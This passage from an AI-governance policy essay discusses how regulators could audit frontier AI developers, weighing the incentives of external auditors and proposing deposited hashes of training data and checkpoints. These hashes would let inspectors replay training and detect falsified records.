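Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on superintelligence, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Like the paid auditors that Zhao and colleagues studied, it also saves money if it approves everything without looking. Licensing may reduce the incentive to be lenient. To deter auditors from skipping the work, CAISI would need its own way of checking whether they had examined the records, such as planting known errors in some of them. Government evaluators would not depend on the company for their income, but they could still lack time or expertise.

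A more basic limitation is that the evaluators described in the SAFE proposal would test only models. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not how it was trained. To check a filing about data, loss and rewards, evaluators would also have to examine the training. One provision would make this necessary even without a disclosure law. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". If computing power were one of those inputs, CAISI would have to measure it and look for undeclared use.

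Inspectors who examined the training would still be relying on the company's own records. A database of training jobs can look complete after someone has deleted a row. A dataset folder can contain exactly what the filing lists because an engineer removed the rest the day before the inspection. Large deceptions of this kind are risky for the company because many people would know about them. A small one may involve only one person, such as an engineer who adds a few hundred texts to one batch, so there may be nobody else who could report it.

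Inspectors can rely on courts, fines and the threat of prosecution when the developer is a private company in their own country, but not when it is a foreign state or a company acting on that state's orders.

### What technical records would add

The two approaches work best together, because commitments made during training would give inspectors a record the company could not quietly rewrite. Suppose a developer had to deposit a hash of its dataset with the regulator before training, then daily hashes of its checkpoints. The regulator would receive no secrets. If a whistleblower handed over a file of pirated novels two years later and said the company had trained on it, inspectors could use the hashes to check whether the company had altered the dataset it showed them.

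The deposited hashes let the regulator test a claim by the company that it downloaded the file but never used it. The regulator can demand the full dataset, confirm that it matches the deposited hash, and search it for the novels. If they are there, the filing was false. Otherwise, the regulator can replay the stretch of training in which the whistleblower says the company used them. If the replay does not lead to the next deposited checkpoint, and the regulator has ruled out hardware differences and software faults, that would be strong evidence that the record is false. The whistleblower's information also solves the main problem of random sampling, because the regulator knows where to look and can find even one false step.

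The records would also protect honest companies. If a former employee makes a false accusation, by mistake or out of malice, the developer can currently offer only its own account in response. With a complete record, it could answer the accusation in days by replaying the disputed training steps in front of an inspector.

A rule could require developers to:

- deposit hashes of the data, code, settings and starting weights before a run begins
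- deposit hashes of checkpoints and of any new data during the run, and report every restart
- keep the full training state at agreed intervals for some years
- replay steps chosen by the regulator, on the developer's own machines if necessary
- keep the scoring programs, the scoring models and the instructions to human raters

Current technology could do most of this. At the 980 gigabytes per checkpoint quoted earlier for a model with 70 billion weights, a thousand checkpoints would total just under a petabyte. Storing them would cost about $20,000 a month at the price assumed earlier, a small sum for a company that can train such a model. Replaying the training on the same type of chip the developer used, with deterministic software, would keep rounding noise from causing false accusations. The developer would still control the machines, so inspectors would have to load known software on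 them or check some of the results against their own computer's. The rule would cover only declared runs, so the regulator would still need inspectors to look for undeclared ones.

Such a rule would protect against rewritten records only for models trained after it took effect, because nobody can deposit a hash before a training run that has already finished. For earlier models, an inspector could still read code, count weights and interview staff. Most measures in the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.
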